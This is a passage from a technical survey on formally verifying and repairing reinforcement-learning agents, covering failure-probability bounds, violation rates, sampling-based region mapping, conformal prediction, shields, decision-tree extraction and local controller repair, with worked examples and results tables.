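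The shortcut was right for two tasks but gave the opposite of the right answer for Crazy Climber, in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. The drifting car shows how this can happen. Its most likely action is to steer back, so a chain with only that action contains no crashes, although the real policy is certain to crash eventually.

The Crazy Climber agent earned an average reward of about 76 per episode in training, at one point for each level climbed, so its collision probability of 1 doesn't mean that it is useless. Because the query had no time limit, that probability is consistent with a collision after ten steps or after ten thousand.

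Gross and Spieker also ran Storm on the environments without any policy. It found that the highest probability any choice of actions could achieve was 1 for all three events. This result does not measure the performance of the trained agent, which crosses the road safely only 70 per cent of the time.

Building the chains took almost all the time. Avoidance has only 15,625 states, but the random policy allows 892,165 transitions between them, about a hundred times as many as the most likely actions alone allow.

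### Bounds for continuous states

A cart's position or a pole's angle can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list every state. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker group the states into boxes and compute an upper bound on the probability of failure for each box. Their tool, MOSAIC, first uses limits on the network's output to divide a box into parts in which the policy always chooses the same action. For each part, it then uses the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state.

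In the MOSAIC experiments, each action had a 20 per cent probability of a fault that made it run twice instead of once, so each part of a box of states has two possible successors. If the probability of failure is at most 0.05 from the normal successor and 0.3 from the faulty one, the upper bound for that part is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. MOSAIC gives the whole box the highest bound of any part, because the real state could be in any of them.

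Large boxes give loose bounds. If the failure probability is 0.1 in one corner of a box and zero elsewhere, the whole box gets a bound of 0.1. MOSAIC therefore splits the starting boxes with high bounds and repeats the calculation, which can show that most of a box is safe.

Bacci and Parker tested agents that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart, using neural networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They calculated upper bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps. The pendulum analysis used up to about 160,000 boxes at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took about 50 minutes. The cart analysis used up to 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero, so no pattern of faults could make the agent fail from there within seven steps.

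Seven steps is very short compared with the agents' training episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. But grouping states does save a lot of computation. When Bacci rounded each state to three decimal places and listed every one, calculations for more than six steps took over five hours.

MOSAIC gives no lower bounds on the probability of failure, so a high upper bound for a box of starting states may reflect a real danger or only a loose approximation. An engineer could find out by running the agent from states in that box, but rare failures would take many runs to observe.

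The agents in those experiments always responded to a state in the same way. For agents that choose at random, Bacci must also allow for action probabilities that vary within a box. An agent might brake with a probability of 0.6 in one corner and 0.9 in another, so Bacci stores the range in the model and assumes the worst value in it. Narrower ranges describe the policy more accurately, but the number of boxes rises exponentially as the permitted range shrinks.

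### The violation rate

Measuring where a policy breaks a property for a single decision needs no model of the environment. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the violation rate, which is the share of the property's input region in which the policy breaks the property:

$$v = \frac{\text{volume of the inputs that violate the property}}{\text{volume of all the inputs that the property covers}}.$$

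The tool ProVe computes the violation rate by splitting the input region into boxes. Suppose a robot must turn when an obstacle is less than half a metre ahead. Its network gives turning a score of 0.3 and driving forward a score equal to the distance $x$ in metres, so the robot wrongly drives forward when $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.5. The true violation rate is 40 per cent, because this range covers 0.2 of the 0.5 metres in which the robot must turn.

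ProVe would start with the whole range from 0 to 0.5. The forward score lies between 0 and 0.5, which includes 0.3, so the result is unclear and ProVe halves the range. From 0 to 0.25, turning always wins and the property holds. The other half is still unclear, so ProVe splits it and finds that every distance from 0.375 to 0.5 violates the property. One more split shows that distances from 0.3125 to 0.375 also violate it. Half the range is now safe, 37.5 per cent violates the property and 12.5 per cent is undecided, so the violation rate is between 37.5 and 50 per cent. Each further split halves the undecided part.

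ProVe uses simple interval bounds, which are loose, but compensates by checking many small boxes at once on a graphics processor. On 15 properties of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, its average times added up to 19 minutes, compared with seven hours for an earlier verifier, Neurify. ProVe was slower on four of the properties that were quicker to check, because loading the data onto the graphics processor takes time.

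The violation rate can distinguish between agents that earn the same reward. Corsi and colleagues trained many networks for the ACAS task and picked six that earned the maximum reward but had different violation rates. A network violated the properties if it turned the aircraft left when another was close on the left, or right when one was close on the right. They estimated how often each network would cause a collision by comparing its choices with the correct ones in a set of dangerous situations. The estimate fell from 14.21 per cent for the network with a violation rate of about 50 per cent to 0.72 per cent for the one with a rate of about 5 per cent.

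An agent can have a low violation rate without having learned its task. Early in training, robots in the same study had few violations because they stayed still or moved around the same point. Later, as they learned shorter routes to their goals, they took more dangerous actions and their violation rates rose.

### Why exact counting is so hard

Computers store inputs with limited precision, so a region contains a finite number of them. Counting exactly how many violate a property is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

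This result follows from the same translation that shows verification to be NP-complete. The translation turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with exactly one counterexample for each assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula. Counting the counterexamples is therefore the same as counting the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

Counting violations is at least as hard as finding a single counterexample, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether any exist. Even a method whose estimates were always within a factor of two of the true count would have to distinguish zero from one, so it could solve 3-SAT. Marzari and colleagues note that no fast deterministic method can guarantee an estimate within any constant factor unless P equals NP.

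Exact methods divide the region into boxes and run a verifier on each one until every box is entirely safe or entirely in violation. For a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took Marzari and colleagues 234 minutes and showed that the property held for 79.1 per cent of the region.

But random sampling can quickly estimate the violation rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. The same researchers ran a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs on a million random input vectors, which took 0.6 seconds. The network satisfied the property for 67.59 per cent of them. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, however many inputs the network has.

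Sampling doesn't show which regions are unsafe, and it can miss small ones. A million samples without a violation would only put the violation rate below about three in a million, by the $3/N$ rule.

### Mapping the region approximately

To locate the regions as well, Marzari and colleagues combined sampling with splitting in a tool called ε-ProVe. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from each box. The tool labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half.

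A box labelled safe may still contain some violations. As with clean test runs, if less than a share $R$ of the box is safe, the chance that $n$ random inputs from it all pass is below $R^n$. For $R = 0.995$, this bound falls to one in a thousand at about 1,380 samples. The tool may have to label thousands of boxes, and it could mislabel any of them. To be 99.9 per cent confident about 10,000 boxes at once, it needs about 3,200 samples in each, which is why the researchers used 3,500.

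ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds on the network for which exact counting took 234 minutes. It found 335 safe boxes that together cover 78.5 per cent of the region, compared with the true figure of 79.1 per cent.

PREMAP, another tool, uses linear relaxation to find boxes that lie wholly inside the target region, so they contain no errors. It uses sampling to estimate how much of the region the boxes cover, and keeps splitting until they cover enough.

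Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced a third tool, RF-ProVe, to produce fewer and larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees on them. A decision tree splits the inputs by simple tests, such as whether the speed is above 3, and each final group forms a box. The tool keeps the boxes in which every training example meets the condition, then tests each box with new random inputs and discards it if any of them fails. On one task, 0.3 per cent of the area the tool reported was wrong with this second check, compared with 3.43 per cent without it.

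The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces the comparison of these tools. The table shows two of the comparison's four tasks, with the numbers of boxes from the original study. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and in Dubin's rejoin an aircraft has to join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Share of target region found | Share of reported area that is wrong | Time |
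|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

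On VCAS, the approximate methods stopped once they had found about 90 per cent of the region, their target. Exact enumeration found all of it but took about 500 times as long as PREMAP. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached 90 per cent, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe was not always the fastest. On the spacecraft landing task, it took 59 seconds, compared with 12 for ε-ProVe, but it needed only 42 boxes, compared with 440.

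The survey describes the target regions as unsafe, but in the original VCAS test the target was the set of inputs for which the network prefers the first of nine pieces of advice. The calculation is the same for any target, but the risk from a gap in the map depends on what the map shows. If the boxes show where an agent is safe, missing a tenth of the safe region only makes the map cautious. If they show where it is unsafe, an engineer who relied on the map would treat the missing tenth of the dangerous inputs as safe. A map of dangerous inputs should therefore be an over-approximation.

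### What the confidence level covers

Both ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe ran with a confidence of 99.9 per cent and a permitted error of 0.5 per cent. ε-ProVe's confidence applies to a whole run, so if someone ran it a thousand times with new random inputs, at most about one run should label a box safe when it contains more than 0.5 per cent violations. RF-ProVe's formula applies the confidence to each box separately, so if it tests a thousand boxes that exceed the permitted error, it might label about one of them safe.

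The permitted error is a share of the box's volume, so every input in the box counts as equally likely. Unlike a proof, this method allows violations in 0.5 per cent of the box, and the agent might spend all its time there. Reducing the permitted error to one in a million would take about 6.9 million samples per box.

The theory also guarantees much less coverage than the tools achieve in tests. ε-ProVe can only find boxes that line up with a grid. If the true safe region consists of boxes at least ten grid cells wide in every direction, the theory guarantees only that the tool finds at least a fraction $0.8^d$ of the region, where $d$ is the number of inputs. That is 64 per cent for two inputs but less than 1 per cent for 22. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from samples.

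### Share of inputs and chance of failure

The violation rate can understate the probability of failure in use, because an agent can meet the inputs that violate the property far more often than their share of the region suggests. Corsi and colleagues call the rate an upper bound on this probability, and support this with a plot of 10,000 episodes of balancing a pole on a cart. In that example, the rate overstates the danger because the agent rarely met the violating inputs.

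Suppose a robot makes the wrong choice for 1 per cent of the possible readings with an obstacle close on its right, all of them readings that a sharp corner produces. If its usual route passes such a corner, half of its encounters with obstacles might involve those readings. In general, if $d_\pi(x)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends at input $x$, the share of its decisions that violate the property is

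$$\sum_{x \text{ violates}} d_\pi(x),$$

which equals the violation rate only by coincidence or if the agent visits every input equally often. The survey makes the underlying point that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. An opponent can shape it too, as KataGo's attackers did.

The violation rate also depends on which region of inputs the engineer chooses. If the engineer doubles the size of the region by adding only inputs that the agent handles correctly, the rate halves even though the agent hasn't changed.

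The share of decisions that are wrong can differ greatly from the probability that a run fails. An agent can often recover from a wrong decision, which lowers the risk, but a run contains many decisions, which raises it. If each decision had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 decisions would end in a crash 63 per cent of the time. Estimating the probability of failure from a violation rate therefore requires either a model of the environment or simulated runs. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long periods as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

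### Conformal prediction

Most methods for computing the probability of failure assume that the environment's behaviour is known. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) check agents in environments whose equations are unknown. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that can bound the errors of a model learned from data without assuming anything about the model's form.

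The basic method needs $n$ recorded cases that the model did not train on. For each, the engineer measures how far the model's prediction was from the true result. To be right with probability $1 - \alpha$, the engineer takes the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $\hat q$. For a new case, the method predicts that the result will lie within $\hat q$ of the model's prediction. With 99 recorded cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. The new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its error is no larger than $\hat q$ at least 90 per cent of the time.

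This argument requires the new case and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, but whole runs can be. Ma and colleagues give each run a single score, the largest of its errors after multiplying each step's error by a weight. Suitable weights make the limits tighter. An engineer could instead calibrate each step separately across many runs and add up the chances of error. However, keeping the total chance of error to 5 per cent over 50 steps would allow only 0.1 per cent per step, which needs at least 999 recorded runs and gives wide limits.

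A reachability calculation then follows every state within those limits and checks that none is unsafe. Checking some starting states does not cover the rest, so Ma and colleagues add a statistical bound that holds for any distribution of starting states. If the limits fail in at most 5 per cent of runs, and at most 2 per cent of starting states fall outside those that passed the check, at least 93 per cent of runs are safe. The researchers also train the policy and the learned model together to extend the period for which they can guarantee safety. They report the strongest guarantees among the methods they compared in seven settings, including drone control and lane following.

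The probability is an average over all the cases the agent might meet, so it may not hold for each kind of case. If 4 per cent of a car's journeys are on icy roads, limits that hold 95 per cent of the time could fail on all of those journeys. The recorded runs must also come from the policy that will be used. A retrained policy visits different states, where the learned model may be less accurate, so the engineer has to record new runs and recalibrate the limits.

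## Removing bad behaviour once it is found

A programmer can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by correcting the lines that cause it, but a neural network has no such lines. Each weight affects the output in many states, so training an agent out of one bad action can also change good actions elsewhere. Engineers can accept that risk and retrain the agent with a penalty for the bad action, or keep training until a verifier proves that the action never occurs. They can also leave the trained network unchanged and override it, either with a shield that checks its actions while it runs or with a permanent repair in selected states.

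### Penalising bad actions in retraining

In Carmel and Katz's method, an engineer marks state-action pairs from a trained agent's runs as desirable or undesirable, without having to define what makes an action bad. An algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples, which can then classify unmarked pairs. The engineer also chooses which quantities the tree may test. For Aurora, these were the ten sending ratios, their averages and differences, and the action.

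The agent then trains again with a changed reward. Whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable, the training program replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r' = \begin{cases} \alpha r & \text{if } r \ge 0,\\ r/\alpha & \text{if } r < 0,\end{cases} \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward of 3,900 becomes 390 and a reward of −200 becomes −2,000. A reward of zero stays at zero, so a bad action at that step brings no penalty, and the penalty is very small if the reward is close to zero. Subtracting a fixed amount would avoid this problem. Carmel and Katz call their formula fairly arbitrary and mention potential-based rewards as an alternative. But those cannot change which policy is best, so they would not help if the original reward favours the bad action.

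The researchers tried the method on Aurora, on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a junction, and on one that plays Snake. In this game, a snake grows with each apple it eats and dies if it hits a wall or its own body.

| Agent | Undesirable action | Marked pairs: undesirable, desirable | Cut in undesirable actions | Extra training time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Lowering the rate on a nearly perfect network | 11,000, 11,000 | About 60% | Up to 38% | Same or higher |
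| Traffic lights | Giving empty lanes a green light while others are jammed | 14,000, 82,000 | 89.4% | About 11% per episode | Higher |
| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 3,500, 18,000 | About 93% | About 1% | About 1.5% lower |

The traffic-light agent's reward rose because its bad actions had been holding up traffic, but it needed 30 to 40 more rounds of training with the heaviest penalties. In Snake, a harsh penalty slightly reduced performance, possibly because a long snake sometimes has to take a detour to avoid trapping itself.

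All these figures are measurements from runs, not proofs. About 40 per cent of Aurora's undesirable actions remained. The measure is the share of all actions that are undesirable, and it can fall even if the agent acts the same way in any given state. For example, a version of Aurora that sends faster fills the link sooner and spends less time on a nearly perfect network, where the bad action is possible.

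The experiments also did not test whether the method works with an expert's unexplained judgements, because the researchers marked the pairs by rule. For Aurora, they looked for very low delays and sending ratios below 1.2. The tree was over 99.5 per cent accurate and largely reproduced this rule, with thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, but it could not test the delays. As a result, it may penalise Aurora for sensibly lowering its rate when delays are rising but no packets have been lost yet.

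### Training until the proof succeeds

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) made verification part of training. Its program divides the range of states into boxes and gives the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the agent takes the same action everywhere in a box. The program then uses the equations of motion to work out which boxes can follow each box. This produces a finite set of states and transitions that an ordinary model checker can test for both safety and liveness properties.

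If a property fails, the program splits the boxes where it failed and resumes training. In Mountain Car, for example, it might split a box covering positions 0 to 0.2 into two at 0.1, so the agent can learn a different action for each half. It splits boxes only along the variables that the property mentions, which keeps the number of boxes down.

The verifier does not have to analyse the network, because it needs only one output for each box. When the researchers enlarged the two layers of the Mountain Car network from 16 to 200 neurons each, the time to check that the car reaches the hilltop rose only from 27 to 29 seconds. For agents trained in the ordinary way, the same change increased the checking time of Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool, from 46 seconds to more than an hour.

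Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six small control tasks. They proved that the property held in all 16 cases for their own agents and in 8 for agents with ordinary training. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the verification tool, Verisig, could not handle the property in six of the other eight cases and gave no conclusive result in two. But simulations found violations in three of those eight. The two kinds of agent earned almost the same rewards.

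Splitting a box lets the agent choose a different action in each half, but it will keep taking a forbidden action if the reward favours that action in both. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own results with Trainify. Its agents broke the required property on three of the same six tasks, though Yang and colleagues used different properties from those in the original study.

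Their alternative, Reintrainer, uses the verifier to help set the penalty for violating a property. After each round of training, it searches for the strictest version of the property that the agent satisfies. If an output has to stay above 0 but the verifier can only prove that it stays above −5, the gap between the two bounds is 5. The penalty can depend on this gap and on how far the state lies inside the region where the property applies. For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer also adjusts the rewards for the decisions that led to the violation. Training ends once the verifier has proved every property and the agent has stopped improving.

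Reintrainer's agents satisfied the required property on all six tasks, and their average rewards were equal to or slightly higher than those from ordinary training. But agents with ordinary training also satisfied it on three tasks, and some of the properties were easy to satisfy. In Mountain Car, for example, the agent only had to avoid accelerating left while moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley. A penalty discourages a forbidden action but does not rule it out, so the loop may never end with a proof.

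### Replacing the network with a decision tree

An engineer can also train a network in the ordinary way and then replace it with a policy that is easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. VIPER first records the network's runs and trains a tree on them. A tree that makes a mistake can reach states the network never visited, so VIPER then runs the tree, looks up what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the examples so far. It repeats this step many times.

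VIPER gives most weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. Let $V(s)$ be the return from following the network from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and then following the network. The weight is

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action. When a pole is almost upright, a push in either direction does little harm, so the weight is low. It is high when the pole is about to fall. In the video game Pong, an unweighted method needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, while VIPER needed 769.

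A decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network because each path through it is a list of simple tests. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the readings in five Pong states could change before the agent's action changed. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

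Imitation can introduce faults, however. In a simpler version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but verification found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that position, a correction nobody could make so directly to a network's weights. They then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The proof shows that the ball always comes back up within 40 steps, so it covers games of any length.

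The proof for balancing a pole on a cart was much weaker because it covered only the first ten steps and used a simplified, linear model of the motion. *VESPA* (2026) confirms the result for those ten steps but reports unsafe states later.

A tree can also copy the network's faults. When Carmel and Katz applied VIPER to their traffic-light agent, the tree made fewer undesirable choices than the original network but clearly more than the agent they had retrained with a penalty.

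The proof applies only to the tree, so the engineer has to use the tree in place of the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified trees that imitate groups of communicating agents. They then ran the original networks and found that the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about the networks, but not a proof. The tree can also earn less reward than the network. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

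### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would break the property. Corsi and colleagues built shields for the five agents they had trained to cross a two-dimensional world, and the shielded agents had no collisions in tests. The shields replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but had to check every one, which multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

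The researchers reduced this overhead by verifying the agent first. Marabou checks the boxes that ε-ProVe has labelled safe, and any box where it finds a counterexample is reclassified as unsafe. The shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

Each agent had about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, so even checking whether the current input is in one of them would take a long time. The researchers merged them into fewer, larger boxes. These also contain some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but it still covers every unsafe input.

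The table includes a second task, in which a robot finds its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors. Computing times are given as multiples of the time without a shield.

| | Two-dimensional world | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time, shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
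| Share of decisions the shield checked | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
| Time saved | 41 to 65% | 21 to 71% |

The multiples are high partly because each shield had to enforce 1,000 formulas. In the two-dimensional world, the formal proofs took about two hours per agent, but an engineer needs to run them only once. The researchers skipped these proofs for the robot and relied on ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee, so the robot's shield may stay off for some unsafe inputs.

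A shield also needs a correct model of how the environment responds. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its shield is designed for brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The car would need 25 metres to stop, so the shield intervenes only when an obstacle is that close. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the car hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second. Underestimating the brakes is safe, but it makes the car brake earlier than necessary. A shield designed for a wet road brakes 50 metres from an obstacle, even when the road is dry and 25 metres would be enough.

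Even with a correct model, a shield may not choose the best safe action. If it looks only one step ahead, it can also act too late, when no safe action is left.

### Repairing selected decisions

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 12 metres per second. Once a second, its policy sets how hard to brake, and the car can slow by at most 6 metres per second every second. The policy wrongly never brakes, so the car makes decisions at 30, 18 and 6 metres from the wall and then crashes. Changing the decision at 6 metres would not prevent the crash, because the car needs at least 12 metres to stop. The latest decision that could prevent it is the one at 18 metres.

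In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, a program that finds and changes such decisions. It runs a reachability analysis until it finds a set of states that could lead to a crash at the next step, then tries other actions for that set. If none is safe, it goes back one decision and looks for an action that allows two safe steps. If that fails, it goes back another decision and looks for three, and so on. For the car, it would find no safe action at 6 metres, so it would go back to the decision at 18 metres. Full braking there leaves the car 9 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second, and braking again stops it with 6 metres to spare.

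An action usually leads from one box of states to several others, and ReachECO has to find a safe next action for each. If every action from a box leads only to states where a crash is already unavoidable, ReachECO adds that box to a list of lost states. Later searches don't need to look further ahead to reject an action that leads there.

ReachECO works on policies that, like Trainify's, take a single action throughout each of a finite number of cells. Two repairs may therefore require different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for actions that satisfy all the repairs and stay close to the original policy. If there are none, ReachECO looks for earlier decisions to change. After each repair, it repeats the reachability analysis from the first affected step, because the repaired agent may reach new states.

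The researchers' controllers are networks that learn in the usual way but run as digital circuits. A repair adds a small circuit that detects the changed cells and corrects the output there, leaving the output in all other cells the same.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the chosen number of steps, or forever if the analysis stops finding new states. They also prove that the program always finishes, returning either a repaired controller or "unknown". If it tries every action and its solver does not run out of time, it will find a repair if there is one its analysis could prove safe. Trying every action usually takes too long, so in practice ReachECO tries only a few and may miss a repair that needs one of the others.

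They tested ReachECO on three tasks. In the first, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front when starting from about 96 per cent of the relevant states from which a crash was avoidable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given only the definition of a crash, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 per cent of the cells.

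When the researchers gave ReachECO the lost states in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 per cent of the cells. Retraining the same controllers on counterexamples, with the same information, also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent of the cells. The researchers also retrained ordinary neural networks for 200,000 steps with a reward for obeying the safety rule. None of these networks was safe in every test run, and in some cases the reward fell substantially.

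The second task was to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit. No tool has proved that the ARCH-COMP competition's own controller does this from everywhere in its starting region. Kresse and colleagues trained three new controllers as circuits and used a larger starting region. After repairing two of them, ReachECO proved all three safe until they docked, which took more than 850 decisions in the longest case. The repairs and proofs took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no changes. Another had passed 1,000 test runs but still needed changes in five cells. The third was safe from only 76 per cent of sampled starts, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

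In the third task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The controller had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The test runs had rarely entered some of these cells, so the possible collision may have been a rare failure or a false alarm from the over-approximation. ReachECO cannot distinguish between the two and changes the policy in both cases.

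All three tasks have only a few state variables, and searches that go back many steps require a lot of computation. In a smaller version of the car-following task, repairs took 163 seconds on average without the list of lost states and 29 seconds with it. ReachECO also cannot repair an ordinary ReLU network. The researchers tried another method, REASSURE, on one such network for car-following. It added a patch of 2,350 parameters that changed only 1.2 per cent of the behaviour, but their verifier could not analyse the patched network, so they could not prove that it was safe.

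### Choosing a remedy

The rewards in the table come from different tasks, so they show only whether each remedy was costly where researchers tried it.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Effect on reward | Where new faults could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in retraining | None, only a measured reduction | From a gain to a loss of about 1.5% | In any state, because all the weights can change |
| Training with a verifier | Proof of the chosen properties | Little or none | In any behaviour that the properties do not cover |
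| Shield | Proof, if the model of the environment is correct | Depends on how often it intervenes and what it chooses | In states where it replaces an action |
| Local repair | Proof, if the equations of motion are correct | A large gain in car-following, almost no change in docking | In repaired cells and in states the agent reaches because of them |

Trainify and ReachECO can't be used on Aurora because both need equations for the environment, and nobody has them for the Internet. A simple shield could still stop Aurora from cutting its rate on an excellent network. It would check whether all 30 readings lie in the excellent range and, if so, replace any negative output with 1. This would prevent the loop that took Aurora down to its minimum rate.

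But this shield would do nothing if a single latency ratio were 1.011 instead of 1.01, so Aurora could still cut its rate. Retraining with a penalty might improve Aurora's behaviour on both sides of that limit, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. An engineer could retrain Aurora first, then add the shield to block any remaining cuts inside the range.

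## What a proof assumes and which agents remain out of reach

Like the shield for Aurora, a proof covers only the conditions it was written for. It does not apply if the property differs from what people want, or if the modelled environment or the network differs from the one they use.

### Properties that miss the intention

Eliyahu and colleagues chose the range from 1.00 to 1.01 by hand to represent low latency, so a proof over that range does not cover Aurora at 1.02. How much this matters depends on the link. If the lowest delay so far is 100 milliseconds, ratios of 1.01 and 1.02 mean delays of 101 and 102 milliseconds, and no user could tell them apart. If the lowest delay is 1 millisecond, any extra delay above 0.01 milliseconds puts the ratio outside the range. The packet-processing noise that hurt Aurora in tests was about a hundred times larger than that, so the proof would seldom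 apply on such a link.

The ratio also depends on the connection's past. Suppose the route changes partway through, and the shortest possible delay rises from 20 to 30 milliseconds. While the new route lasts, the ratio cannot fall below 1.5, even if the route carries no other traffic. An engineer would call this network excellent, but it does not count as excellent under the property.

A wider range would come closer to what people mean, but would also be more likely to contain a violation. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest instead a tool that finds the inputs for which the property holds. This would remove the hand-picked constants, but someone would still have to judge whether the resulting region covers the conditions that matter.

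Properties that use words instead of measurements can miss the intention too. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. In temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, this becomes

$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \wedge \Box\Diamond O_2 \wedge \Box(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \wedge \Diamond B.$$

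The symbol $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ "eventually", $\Rightarrow$ "implies" and $\neg$ "not". Each of $O_1$, $O_2$, $C$ and $B$ is true when the robot is in the corresponding room.

A robot that visits each office once a year satisfies this formula, though its owners probably wanted more frequent visits. In another respect, the formula is too strict. If people can walk into the conference room at any moment, someone might enter while the robot is there, which would break the rule. The robot is guaranteed to follow the rule only if it never enters the room.

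### Errors in the model of the environment

An over-approximation supports a proof only if it contains everything that can happen. Even Aurora's permissive transition relation leaves some things out. For example, the sending ratio has no finite value during an outage because no acknowledgements arrive, so the program that supplies Aurora's inputs has to substitute a number. A proof for ratios up to 100 covers the outage only if that number is 100 or less.

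Learned controllers for computer networks are especially exposed to such errors. Designers usually train them on an emulator and expect them to work on the real Internet, where the transitions between states differ. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that the standard theory of machine learning offers guarantees about new data only when they come from the same source as the training data. Training on the live network would not remove the problem, because routes change and new senders arrive. A proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, but its transition relation still has to be right for the new conditions.

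The agent's presence can make a model out of date. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions evidence that people who are used to autonomous vehicles may drive more aggressively around them. A traffic model based on recordings from before the vehicles arrived would leave out this behaviour.

Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the assumptions while the agent runs. For Aurora, a small program could compare each new reading with the limits in the proof and switch to CUBIC, the standard method, if a reading falls outside them. This works best if the first failed assumption does little harm. If a car's brakes are weaker than modelled, the car may already be too close to the obstacle to stop when the check detects the problem.

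### Inputs whose meaning nobody can write down

Each of Aurora's 30 inputs has a meaning, so people can describe excellent network conditions as a list of input ranges. Eliyahu and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where the neural network receives raw images and has to extract the meaningful features itself. The number of possible 84-by-84-pixel frames with 256 shades of grey has about 17,000 digits, and no known formula picks out all the frames that show a pedestrian ahead.

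A verifier can prove that small changes in the brightness of one recorded image's pixels do not alter the agent's action. But if a pedestrian in the scene steps to the left, some pixels may change from black to white. A range of pixel values wide enough to include that change would also include images of almost anything else.

One workaround is to leave the images out of the proof. A separate network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the proof assumes this estimate is never wrong by more than a set amount. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and its distance estimates can be up to 2 metres too long. Its shield must then brake when the estimate reaches 27 metres. The 2-metre figure comes from tests on recorded images, so the proof is only as reliable as those tests. If low sun makes the estimate 5 metres too long, the car starts braking 22 metres from the obstacle and hits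 it.

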